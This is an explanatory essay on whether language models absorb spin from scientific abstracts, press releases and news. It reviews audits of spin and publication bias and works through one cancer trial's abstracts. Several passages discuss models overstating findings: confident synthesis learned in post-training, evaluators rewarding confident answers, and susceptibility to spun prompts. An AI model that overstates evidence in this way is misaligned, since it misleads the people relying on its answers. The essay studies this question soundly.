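# Do Language Models Inherit the Spin in Scientific Abstracts and Press Coverage?

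## Spin, training data and the question of inheritance

In scientific writing, spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than its data justify. It appears in journal abstracts, in university and company press releases, and in news stories based on both. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes all three, so they may come to overstate scientific findings themselves.

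Some authors write as though the matter were settled. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, asserts that models inherit the positive bias of the literature, but later concedes that the paper offers no empirical validation. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that an automated research system inherits a "distorted prior", meaning a skewed starting expectation about how often hypotheses hold up. Both may be right, but "inherit" can mean several things here, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

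### What counts as spin

The word comes from politics, where a spin doctor presents events in a favourable light. According to van Hoesel's *A Brief Overview of Spin*, its use for scientific papers apparently goes back to a 1995 article by Richard Horton on the rhetoric of research, and researchers still have no single agreed definition. In *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and found four kinds of definition. Twenty reports defined it as reporting practices that distort how readers interpret a result, nine as a mismatch between results and conclusions, three as causal language that the study design could not support, and three as overinterpretation or unjustified extrapolation. The definition above covers all four.

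*Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) describes spin as a way to distort science reporting "without actually lying". For example, a treatment that lowers a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves the risk, and also lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. Both descriptions are true, but an author who gives only the first makes the treatment sound much better. Successful studies can be spun too. Boutron and Ravaud cite a report on packages of care for elderly people with a relative risk of 0.95, a small but statistically solid reduction of 5%. Its authors concluded that such care can help elderly people live safely and independently.

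The definition of spin does not depend on motive, because Boutron and Ravaud consider it almost impossible to tell whether an author misunderstood the methods, copied common practice, acted unconsciously or meant to mislead.

Spin differs from publication bias, fraud and plain error. Publication bias is the greater chance that a study is published when its result is positive. It affects which studies reach print, whereas spin affects how authors write up the ones that do. If twenty teams test a useless drug and only the one with a lucky result publishes, the literature misleads even if that team describes its result accurately. Fraud involves inventing or falsifying data, but a spun abstract can rest on real data with every figure correct. A plain error, such as a misplaced decimal point, is as likely to make a treatment look worse as to make it look better.

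These boundaries are not always clear. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of basic statistics are widespread even among people with advanced training. An author who sincerely misreads a result in the treatment's favour has both made an error and produced spin. Researchers also disagree about whether leaving a planned outcome out of the paper altogether counts as spin. Chiu and colleagues treat it as separate, while Boutron and Ravaud count selective reporting of outcomes as a form of spin.

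### One trial, two abstracts

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints two versions of the abstract of a breast cancer trial, the published one and one that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The trial followed 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. Both versions replace the drugs' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B", but the figures match those in *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) for a North American trial that compared fulvestrant, then a new drug, with anastrozole.

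A trial's primary outcome is the measure its investigators choose in advance to answer the main question. Choosing in advance matters because a team that measures many things will probably find one that looks good by chance. Here the primary outcome was time to progression, which is how long the cancer took to get worse. The median was 5.4 months on treatment A and 3.4 months on comparator B. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression over the whole follow-up, was 0.92, meaning that women on treatment A progressed at a rate about 8% lower than those on comparator B.

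The P value for this difference was .43. If the two drugs were equally good and every other assumption behind the analysis held, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 43 of every 100 such trials. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when P is .05 or lower, so this one was far from significant. The P value does not mean that there is a 43% chance that the drugs are equally good. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that reading first among 25 common misinterpretations.

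The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14. This is roughly the range of hazard ratios that fit the data reasonably well, again if the assumptions hold. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals that researchers compute this way contain the true value. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading the 95% as the probability that any single interval contains it. This interval includes progression rates from 26% lower to 14% higher on treatment A, so the trial did not show which drug was better.

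The published abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B, with efficacy measures slightly in A's favour, and was an additional treatment option. In the neutral version, treatment A was "not more effective". The two versions also differ in which results they include.

| Outcome | Treatment A | Comparator B | Comparison | Published version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
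| Time to progression (primary), median | 5.4 months | 3.4 months | hazard ratio 0.92, P = .43 | yes | yes |
| Objective response rate | 17.5% | 17.5% | no difference | yes | yes |
| Response or at least 24 weeks of stable disease | 42.2% | 36.1% | P = .26 | yes | no |
| Duration of response, responding patients | 19.0 months | 10.8 months | no test given | yes | no |
| Duration of response, all patients | – | – | ratio 1.35, P < .01 | yes | yes |
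| Time to treatment failure, median | 4.6 months | 3.3 months | hazard ratio 0.96, P = .69 | no | yes |
| Deaths | 35.4% | 33.5% | no test given | no | yes |

The reported result does not support "at least as effective". To show that one drug is no worse than another, investigators normally decide in advance how much worse would be tolerable, then check that the whole confidence interval excludes anything worse than that. The abstract gives no such margin, and the interval allows for a progression rate 14% higher. The phrase presents a failure to find a difference as a finding of equality or better. Chiu and colleagues report that several audits of nonsignificant trials found this to be the most common form of spin.

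The unqualified "not more effective" in the neutral version also goes beyond the data, because the interval includes a progression rate 26% lower. Greenland and colleagues stress that a nonsignificant result does not demonstrate the absence of an effect. A careful author would write that the trial did not show treatment A to be better, and that the data are consistent with a moderate advantage as well as a small disadvantage.

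A spun claim can also turn out to be true. Vergote and Robertson describe a planned analysis that combined this trial with a sister trial, for a total of 851 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.10. The worst plausible case was now a progression rate 10% higher, down from 14% higher, so "at least as effective" was better supported than when it was first written. Whether a claim is spun depends on how well it fit the data its authors had at the time.

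Claim strength is how firmly and broadly a finding is stated, whatever the evidence. It rises when an author replaces a hedge such as "may" with a booster such as "clearly", or moves from "the women in this trial" to "women with breast cancer". Warranted strength is the claim strength that the study's design and data support. Excess assertion is the amount by which claim strength exceeds warranted strength. By this definition, "at least as effective" carries excess assertion. So, to some degree, does a flat "not more effective", though nobody would call it spin, because it doesn't favour the drug.

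### How text gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set most of them during pretraining, when they have the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which is good at continuing almost any kind of text.

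Pretraining does not check whether a conclusion is warranted. When an abstract says "treatment A was at least as effective", training adjusts the weights to make "effective" more likely after the words before it, and the hazard ratio a few lines earlier matters only to the extent that it helps predict that word. The training data may also include sceptical reviews, statistics textbooks and reports of failed replications, and to predict text well, a model has to match the style of each. Pretraining on spun abstracts will therefore teach a model what spun abstracts look like, but it is much less clear that it teaches the model to spin its answers to plain questions or to overestimate a drug's benefit.

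Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which means training it further on example instructions and answers, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. This changes the weights again and can introduce habits the base model did not have.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, such as the user's question, a pasted abstract, or documents fetched by a search tool. This text affects the current conversation but doesn't change the weights. A spun sentence can therefore influence an answer either because the model was trained on it months or years earlier or because it appears in the current prompt.

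### Three claims under one name

When people say that models inherit spin, they may mean that spin in a prompt sways the model reading it. A researcher can give a model the published breast cancer abstract and ask how beneficial treatment A is, then do the same with the neutral version. The change in the model's judgment is its susceptibility to spin. Yun and colleagues measured this in 22 models and found that all of them were susceptible. Masking the drug names makes the test cleaner because the model has little to go on beyond the abstract, but it also means that the result shows almost nothing about what a model has learned about fulvestrant. A model trained on text without any spin might be just as easily swayed because it takes an author's conclusion at face value.

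A different claim is that models have learned an overconfident way of writing about science. One could test this by giving a model only the numerical results, with no authors' conclusion to copy, and asking it for an abstract. The literature certainly contains stock phrases for a model to learn. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 review, found that authors often described nonsignificant findings as "encouraging" or as a "trend toward improvement". A model that uses such phrases whenever P is .08 has learned a convention of the genre, but it might still answer soberly if asked directly whether the drug works.

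The most serious claim is that models have learned inflated beliefs about what is true. "Beliefs" here can mean simply the answers and probabilities that a model gives consistently, however the question is worded. Researchers can test for them by asking a model, without showing it a source, whether fulvestrant delays progression longer than anastrozole, or how likely a certain kind of trial is to succeed, and comparing the answer with the best evidence. Chauhan's "distorted prior" requires inflated beliefs in this sense. Chauhan also estimates how skewed the literature is by taking the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful and subtracting the share that hold up. For psychology, that is about 92% minus 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. But this gap combines spin with publication bias, and it describes the published record without showing how much of the skew passes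 into any model's weights.

The three can occur in any combination. A model could hedge every sentence and still greatly overestimate the success rate of new drugs. It could also have accurate beliefs but abandon them when the prompt contains a confident abstract.

### Why overstatement alone does not show inheritance

If a model, asked about fulvestrant with no document in view, answers that the drug is clearly superior to anastrozole, that is excess assertion. Inherited spin is only the part of a model's excess assertion that is caused by overstatement in its training text, and there are many other possible causes. Chauhan points to post-training, because a model that developers have trained to produce helpful and coherent text can turn mixed evidence into a confident synthesis. If the system searches the literature before it answers, the search may favour abstracts that support the hypothesis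 in the query, and the overstatement then arrives through the prompt. Automated evaluators, which are models that score the output of other models, may prefer fluent and confident answers. A request for a short, simple answer also leads a model to omit caveats, whatever its training text was like.

Publication bias can also lead a model to overestimate how often trials succeed, even when every report is honest. Suppose 40 of 100 trials succeed, and journals publish all 40 successes but only 20 of the 60 failures. In the published reports that a model learns from, the success rate is 67%, while the true rate is 40%. Rewriting every abstract in neutral language would not correct this error, because it comes from the unpublished failures rather than from spin.

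Lee suggests checking whether models' predictions err more in medical fields with worse publication bias, and argues that a correlation would be evidence of a direct cause. That seems too strong, because those fields may also have trials that are harder to predict, or less training text overall. Isolating the effect of spin would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on the original text and the other on text that made the same claims only as strongly as the evidence warranted.

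A model can also inherit spin and still write cautiously. Post-training can teach an assistant to add "may" and "more research is needed" to everything it writes about medicine without correcting an estimate of a treatment's benefit that pretraining had pushed too high.

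## Audits of abstracts, press releases and news stories

A model can inherit spin only if its training text contains some. Researchers measure how common spin is by comparing the claims in a sample of abstracts, press releases or news stories with the studies' results and recording whether the claims go beyond those results. People did this coding in nearly all of the audits so far, although automated detectors of exaggeration exist. Because the coding takes judgment, two people usually code each text separately and then settle their disagreements. A statistic called kappa measures their initial agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

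### Trials that missed their primary outcome

The most cited audit is *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010). It started with 616 reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance, from December 2006. It kept the 72 that compared separate groups of patients side by side, had a clearly identified primary outcome and found no statistically significant difference on it. Spin is fairly easy to recognise in these trials because a conclusion that stresses the treatment's benefits is at odds with the main result. Coders don't have to judge whether a benefit is large enough to justify the wording.

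Two readers found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%). In 24% of the abstracts, the conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. Spin was less common elsewhere, appearing in 18% of titles and 38% of the abstracts' results sections. In the body of the papers, it appeared in 29% of results sections, 43% of discussions and 50% of conclusions.

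Much of this spin is mild. Eight of the audits that Chiu and colleagues reviewed graded its severity. Spin counted as "high" when, for example, a conclusion expressed no uncertainty, omitted the nonsignificant primary outcome or recommended the treatment for clinical use. High spin appeared in 30% of 474 abstracts and 22% of 346 main texts.

Abstracts are short, and authors can spin one by choosing what to leave out. One audit in the same review covered wound-care trials with no clearly specified primary outcome. Of 43 reports, 32 included at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

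Occasionally there is evidence that spin is deliberate. Chiu and colleagues quote an internal drug-company email, with the subject line "spinning Serpell" after the study's lead investigator, whose sender asked how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs". But industry funding does not seem to be the main source of spin. When Chiu and colleagues pooled seven audits covering 1,110 studies, spin was only 1.08 times as common in industry-funded studies as in others, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34. Removing industry-funded papers from a model's training data would therefore probably not remove much of the spin.

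Later audits of nonsignificant trials in single fields found rates of spin above and below the original 58%. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) found spin in 57% of abstracts from 93 trials in six high-impact journals. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022) found a much lower rate, 33%, in five leading journals. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (2019) found a rate of 56% in 78 acupuncture trials. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found the highest of these rates, 78%.

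### Why these percentages do not describe all papers

None of these figures measures the share of all trial abstracts that contain spin, let alone of all scientific abstracts. The dentistry audit began with 182 trial abstracts but checked for spin only in the 51 with a nonsignificant primary outcome. It found spin in 40 of them, which is 78% of the abstracts it checked but 22% of the 182. If the other 131 all contained spin too, the overall share would be 94%, so the audit shows only that the true figure is between 22% and 94%.

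Spin may well be less common across all trials than in those with nonsignificant primary outcomes, because authors whose trial succeeded have less to explain away. In the review by Chiu and colleagues, a nonsignificant primary outcome was the only factor that several audits linked to more spin. For superiority trials, which aim to show that one treatment is better than another, the median rate of spin in abstracts was 60.5% when the primary outcome was nonsignificant and 16.3% in samples without that restriction, though the second figure comes from only two audits. Publication bias also leaves nonsignificant trials underrepresented in print.

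But coders may also find less spin in successful trials because their forms are poor at catching it. The 2010 form was designed to catch attempts to hide or explain away a null result. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) adapted it to trials with any result, and also counted problems such as inadequate claims of safety and inappropriate extrapolation. They found spin in the abstract conclusions of 28 of 70 trials (40%), although only 24 had failed on all their primary outcomes. All 70 trials had press releases, so this is not a random sample either.

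Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017), in *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, examined 60 trials from 2014 whose abstracts concluded that a treatment worked. Coders classified each abstract's claim without reading the full paper, and classified the primary results separately. The researchers then compared the two using a fixed rule. A claim of superiority, for instance, required a significant result on every primary outcome. By this rule, 20 of the 60 abstracts (33%) overstated their results, a rate that applies only to abstracts claiming a treatment works.

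Boutron, Dutton and colleagues measured how often authors spin a trial that missed its primary outcome, while Shinohara and colleagues measured how often a claim of effectiveness is too strong. The second rate is closer to what a reader of a positive abstract needs to know, but it isn't an overall rate, because the sample leaves out authors who admitted that their treatment had failed.

### Other kinds of study and other fields

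"Systematically overstates" implies that errors lean in one direction. Audits that look only for spin cannot establish this, because their coders record only errors that favour the treatment. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* documents the opposite error among 94 trial reports that did not claim a treatment difference. For 54% of the comparisons, the trial authors concluded flatly that there was no benefit, and only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions. Such conclusions also assert too much, like "not more effective" in the neutral version of the breast cancer abstract, and a model could learn this error just as easily.

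There is also evidence that authors often favour the treatment in studies other than nonsignificant trials. In studies without random assignment, the usual problem is causal language. People who take a supplement may live longer because they are richer or exercise more, so "the supplement extends life" is too strong. In one sample that Chiu and colleagues describe, 53% of 128 abstracts of nonrandomised treatment studies used causal language or an unduly firm tone. In another, 56% of observational studies recommended a change in clinical practice, and 86% of those did so without calling for a randomised trial first.

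Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, can also contain spin. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* (2022) reports at least one of nine severe types of spin in 38% of 200 abstracts. The most common type was selective reporting or overemphasis of results that favoured the treatment. A 2026 audit of reviews on root canal treatment, *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses*, found spin to be common, but 69% of the abstracts had none of the nine severe types. How common spin appears in such samples depends a good deal on whether the audit counts mild kinds. Results vary widely even within one field, with *Spin in dental publications* (2024), which surveys audits of dental trials and reviews, giving rates from 30% to 86%.

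Nearly all of this evidence concerns medicine. Van Hoesel notes that spin research has concentrated on biomedicine, especially randomised trials and systematic reviews. Even within biomedicine, Chiu and colleagues found no audits of animal studies. So "systematically overstates" fairly describes how authors report trials that missed their primary outcome. It is plausible for much of the rest of medicine, but these audits provide almost no evidence about physics, economics or history.

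Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared a much broader range of fields, using a language model as the reader. Thelwall drew up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals from the publisher MDPI, on subjects ranging from agronomy and electronics to the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, was given the full text of each article and asked to name the main result, then rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The analysis included only articles with scores for all three sections, about 14,000 of the 34,000 sampled. Only 193 of these came from the humanities journal.

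In six of the eight journals, the model rated the claim weakest in the discussion. The strongest version was sometimes in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and sometimes in the conclusions. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. The human coders of the 2010 audit similarly found more spin in the conclusions of abstracts and papers than in discussions.

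Thelwall's result is suggestive, but it covers one model and one publisher, and no human checked the scores. Thelwall argues that a human check was unnecessary because the question was how models read papers. That is reasonable for Thelwall's purpose, but a human expert might not find the abstracts stronger. The model also received the whole article in one prompt and scored all the sections together. It may have rated discussions as cautious partly because discussions usually are, and it might score an abstract differently on its own.

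A bigger problem for the question of spin is that these scores measure how strongly a claim is stated, but not whether the evidence justifies that strength. If an abstract scores 8 and the discussion 7, the abstract may be too strong or the discussion too cautious. Thelwall also did not test what a model says about a finding after learning it from the abstract alone, so the conclusion that such a model may be overconfident is a prediction.

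### From the abstract to the news

Yavchitz and colleagues looked for spin in the abstracts, press releases and news coverage of 70 trials. They took the press releases from EurekAlert!, an online service for science news, and searched a newspaper database for related stories. Spin appeared in 47% of the press releases. For the 41 trials with news coverage, spin appeared in 41% of abstracts, 46% of press releases and 51% of news stories.

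Spin became slightly more common from abstract to press release to news story, but most of it started in the abstract. When the abstract's conclusion had spin, 93% of press releases had it too, compared with 17% when it did not. Abstract spin was the only factor that still predicted spin in the press release after adjustment for journal type and trial size. Coders agreed only moderately on what counted as spin (average kappa 0.56), so small differences in how often it appeared mean little.

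Separate pairs of assessors then read either the full papers or the press releases, but not both, and judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read the papers considered it beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials, compared with 55 for those who read the press releases.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with 668 related news stories. They coded three kinds of claim. They rated advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the public, and causal claims on seven, from no statement through "is associated with", "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". For research on animals, cells or simulations, they noted whether a text presented the finding as one about humans. They counted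 a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article. Agreement between coders was high, with a mean kappa of 0.88.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases in the analysis | Exaggerated press releases | Exaggerated news stories when the press release was exaggerated | Exaggerated news stories when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More explicit advice | 213 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
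| Stronger causal claim from correlational data | 182 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Inference to humans from non-human research | 105 | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues measured something different from Yavchitz and colleagues, which may explain why these figures suggest that universities add a lot of spin, whereas Yavchitz and colleagues found that press releases mostly repeated it. Sumner and colleagues took the journal article as their baseline, so they measured how much stronger claims became after it. If a paper stated on the basis of a correlation that wine causes stress, and the press release repeated this, they recorded no exaggeration. They note that their rates are probably underestimates for this reason. Yavchitz and colleagues compared each text with the results of the trial, so they also caught spin that was already in the abstract. They also studied randomised trials, where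 causal language is usually justified, so there was less room to exaggerate by claiming causation.

Journals' own press releases may be somewhat less exaggerated. The same group applied its coding scheme to them in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016). The group found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%, according to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (2018).

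In the 2014 sample, press releases about correlational studies also led to almost three news stories each, if they were covered at all. Training data that includes this coverage may contain an overstated claim several times for each copy of the original paper.

### What happens when press releases are more careful

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news does not prove that one causes the other, because press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same findings. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the link with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices.

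Before each press release went out, the researchers randomly assigned it to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the study design, with "may increase" or "is associated with" for observational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only a harmless synonym change. Press offices could refuse any suggestion. Coders who did not know which group each release was in then examined 2,257 news stories.

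The main analysis compared the groups as randomised, regardless of the releases' final wording. When the researchers had tried to align the wording, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% otherwise, a small but statistically significant difference. The differences for the stories' main claims (62% and 60%) and for statements about causality (15% and 10%) were not significant.

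The trial had little chance of finding a large effect because the releases in the different groups ended up so similar. Many press officers were already writing cautiously. In the final releases on observational studies, 91% of main claims were suitably cautious with the intervention, compared with 82% without it.

A second analysis ignored the random assignment and compared releases by their actual wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release headline did and 32% when it did not. About 20% of news stories included a statement about causality when the release had one, and under 1% did otherwise. These gaps are much larger, but they are again correlations, and careful releases may differ from careless ones in other ways. But journalists read press releases and are unlikely to have come up with such specific caveats themselves, so at least part of the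 effect is probably real.

Cautious releases did not seem to get less coverage. About 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims with the evidence. Sumner and colleagues had also found no significant difference in coverage between exaggerated and unexaggerated releases.

Press releases may also be improving. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) reports a drop in causal overstatement after the 2014 audit came out, but notes that natural fluctuation or other changes could explain the drop. If the improvement is real, the amount of exaggeration in a model's training text depends partly on when that text was written.

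### How spin affects human readers

Spin can affect how clinicians judge a treatment. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014), 300 clinicians with research experience each read the abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Half read the original abstract, which had spin in its conclusion, and half read a version without spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

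They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous but were more interested in reading the full article. (The printed interval for rigour, −1.13 to 0.05, includes zero, which does not fit the P value of .034. A missing minus sign before 0.05 would explain this.) The groups did not differ significantly in how important they thought the study was or whether they saw a need for another trial.

This effect is modest, and another trial did not find it. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) randomised 622 Japanese primary care physicians to abstracts with or without overstated conclusions. The two groups' ratings of the treatment's effect did not differ significantly, and physicians who saw the overstated version considered the conclusion less valid. These abstracts reported the primary outcomes clearly, so readers could check the conclusion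 against the numbers. Of the two further trials van Hoesel lists, one found an effect and the other, van Hoesel's own in clinical psychology, did not. Spin in abstracts probably sways some expert readers a little, and less when the abstract reports the main result clearly.

Spin in news stories has a larger effect on patients. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues recruited 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers for *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019). Each participant read one news story about a drug, either with its original spin or rewritten without it, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients. For stories about laboratory and animal studies, the average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without. The averages were 7.6 and 5.8 for early trials without random assignment, and 7.2 and 4.9 for later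 randomised trials.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers built the test. They looked for stories with spin in both the headline and the text, and when several stories covered the same study, they used the one with the most spin. They also added cautions to the rewritten versions. Readers of a rewritten story about an animal study, for example, might learn that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cell cultures are approved for patients. The differences therefore combine the effects of removing spin and adding a warning, and removing the spin alone might have lowered the ratings less.

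## Published results compared with trial registries and replications

An audit of spin compares a text with the study it describes, so it can't detect publication bias. To measure that bias, researchers need information about unpublished studies. Some start from a registry, which lists studies before anyone knows their results. Others repeat published studies and see how often they get the same findings.

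### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register the supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify their methods in advance and later submit the results, good or bad. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files as a complete record of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then searched for a journal article on each.

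The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive, and only 3 were reported as unsuccessful. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of all 74 trials by the FDA's assessment.

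Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo measured in standard deviations. In the FDA's data, the average was 0.31 for all the trials, 0.37 for the published ones and 0.15 for the unpublished ones. The results in the journal articles averaged 0.41. So of the 0.10 inflation, roughly 0.06 came from leaving out the unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way articles reported the published ones.

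In the 11 misleading articles, the authors highlighted a positive result as if it were the main one, although the trial had failed on the primary outcome recorded in the FDA's files. Nine of the articles left out the primary result. Audits of spin can easily miss this misreporting, because a coder who had only the article would see a successful trial.

Reading all the articles together might not help either. Statisticians often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which plots each study's estimate against its precision. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot tends to look lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* used the same data and found no visible asymmetry in the plots of published results for any of the 12 drugs, even though 23 of the 74 trials were missing.

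The bias has since shrunk, at least for antidepressants. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported 7 of the other 15 (47%) in agreement with the FDA, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The original study counted 3 of 36.) Six were never published. The remaining two appeared only in a combined article, which handled dropouts differently and reported a significant benefit.

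The journals' average effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the inflation was half what it had been for the older drugs. It fell to about zero when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in these trials, so this restriction removes many of the results that companies would be tempted to hide. The sample was also small, with four drugs of one type. Still, neither drug from 2013 showed reporting bias, and stricter rules on registering trials probably helped. A language model trained on the whole literature also learns from the older articles, which inflated effects more.

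### Null results in the social sciences

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found a similarly complete record outside medicine. They tracked 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 run by TESS, a US programme that conducts survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Experiments with null results made up 22% of the total but less than 10% of those published.

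Journals seem to have rejected few null results, because few were submitted. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published. Researchers may have expected rejection, though. Of 26 who explained by email what had happened to their null result, 15 thought such results had no chance of publication. Two had later published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Readers could not tell from those two papers alone that a larger, more representative experiment had produced a null result.

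Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

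Publication bias may not explain the whole difference. Researchers might choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, or to repeat findings they already doubt. However, the preprint of *An excess of positive results* reports that excluding direct replications raised their share of positive results only to 50%.

Even without a comparison, there is reason to distrust the 96% figure. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that it is at odds with the field's low statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with 80% power would confirm only about 80% of them.

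### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a treatment has a small true effect of 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2), and many teams test it with 50 people in each of two groups. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is about √(2/50) = 0.2. An estimate is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a positive estimate has to exceed about 0.39, and a team that correctly estimates the effect at 0.2 cannot get a significant result.

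About 17% of the teams get a significant positive result by overestimating the effect. Their average estimate follows from the formula for a normal distribution with its lower part cut off. The cutoff is (0.39 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0.96 standard errors above the truth, so the average is

0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96)/(1 − Φ(0.96)) ≈ 0.50,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. This is 2.5 times the true effect.

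If only these studies appear, each paper can still be sound. A typical one reports an effect of 0.50 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.89, which includes the true value. But a reader who averaged 20 such papers would get a narrower interval, from about 0.41 to 0.59, which excludes the true value. A language model that read every paper accurately would also get the effect size wrong.

Larger studies reduce the problem, because they can detect a small effect without overestimating it:

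| People per group | Smallest significant positive estimate | Studies that reach it | Average estimate among those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |

This may partly explain why the newer antidepressant trials showed less inflation, since their median size was about three times that of the older ones. Publishing some of the nonsignificant results also reduces inflation a good deal. Franco and colleagues found that 60% of strong results and 20% of null results were published. If journals published significant and nonsignificant results at those rates, the average with 50 people per group would be about 0.28 instead of 0.50.

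Selective publication can also make a false claim look true. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) models readers who update their beliefs correctly after each published result but don't allow for unpublished ones. If a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and misses a true one 40% of the time, a positive result is 12 times as likely when the claim is true (60% against 5%). It therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 12, while a negative result divides them by about 2.4 (95% against 40%).

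Suppose that 1,000 teams test a false claim. About 50 get a positive result and 950 a negative one. If journals publish all the positive results and a tenth of the negative ones, the reader sees 50 positive papers and 95 negative ones. Negative papers are the majority, but each positive result outweighs nearly three negative ones, so the reader ends up almost certain that the claim is true.

Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, false claims were likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results were at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. The risk was lower if journals became more willing to publish negative results as a claim gained acceptance. This seems realistic, since a failure is more newsworthy when people expect success.

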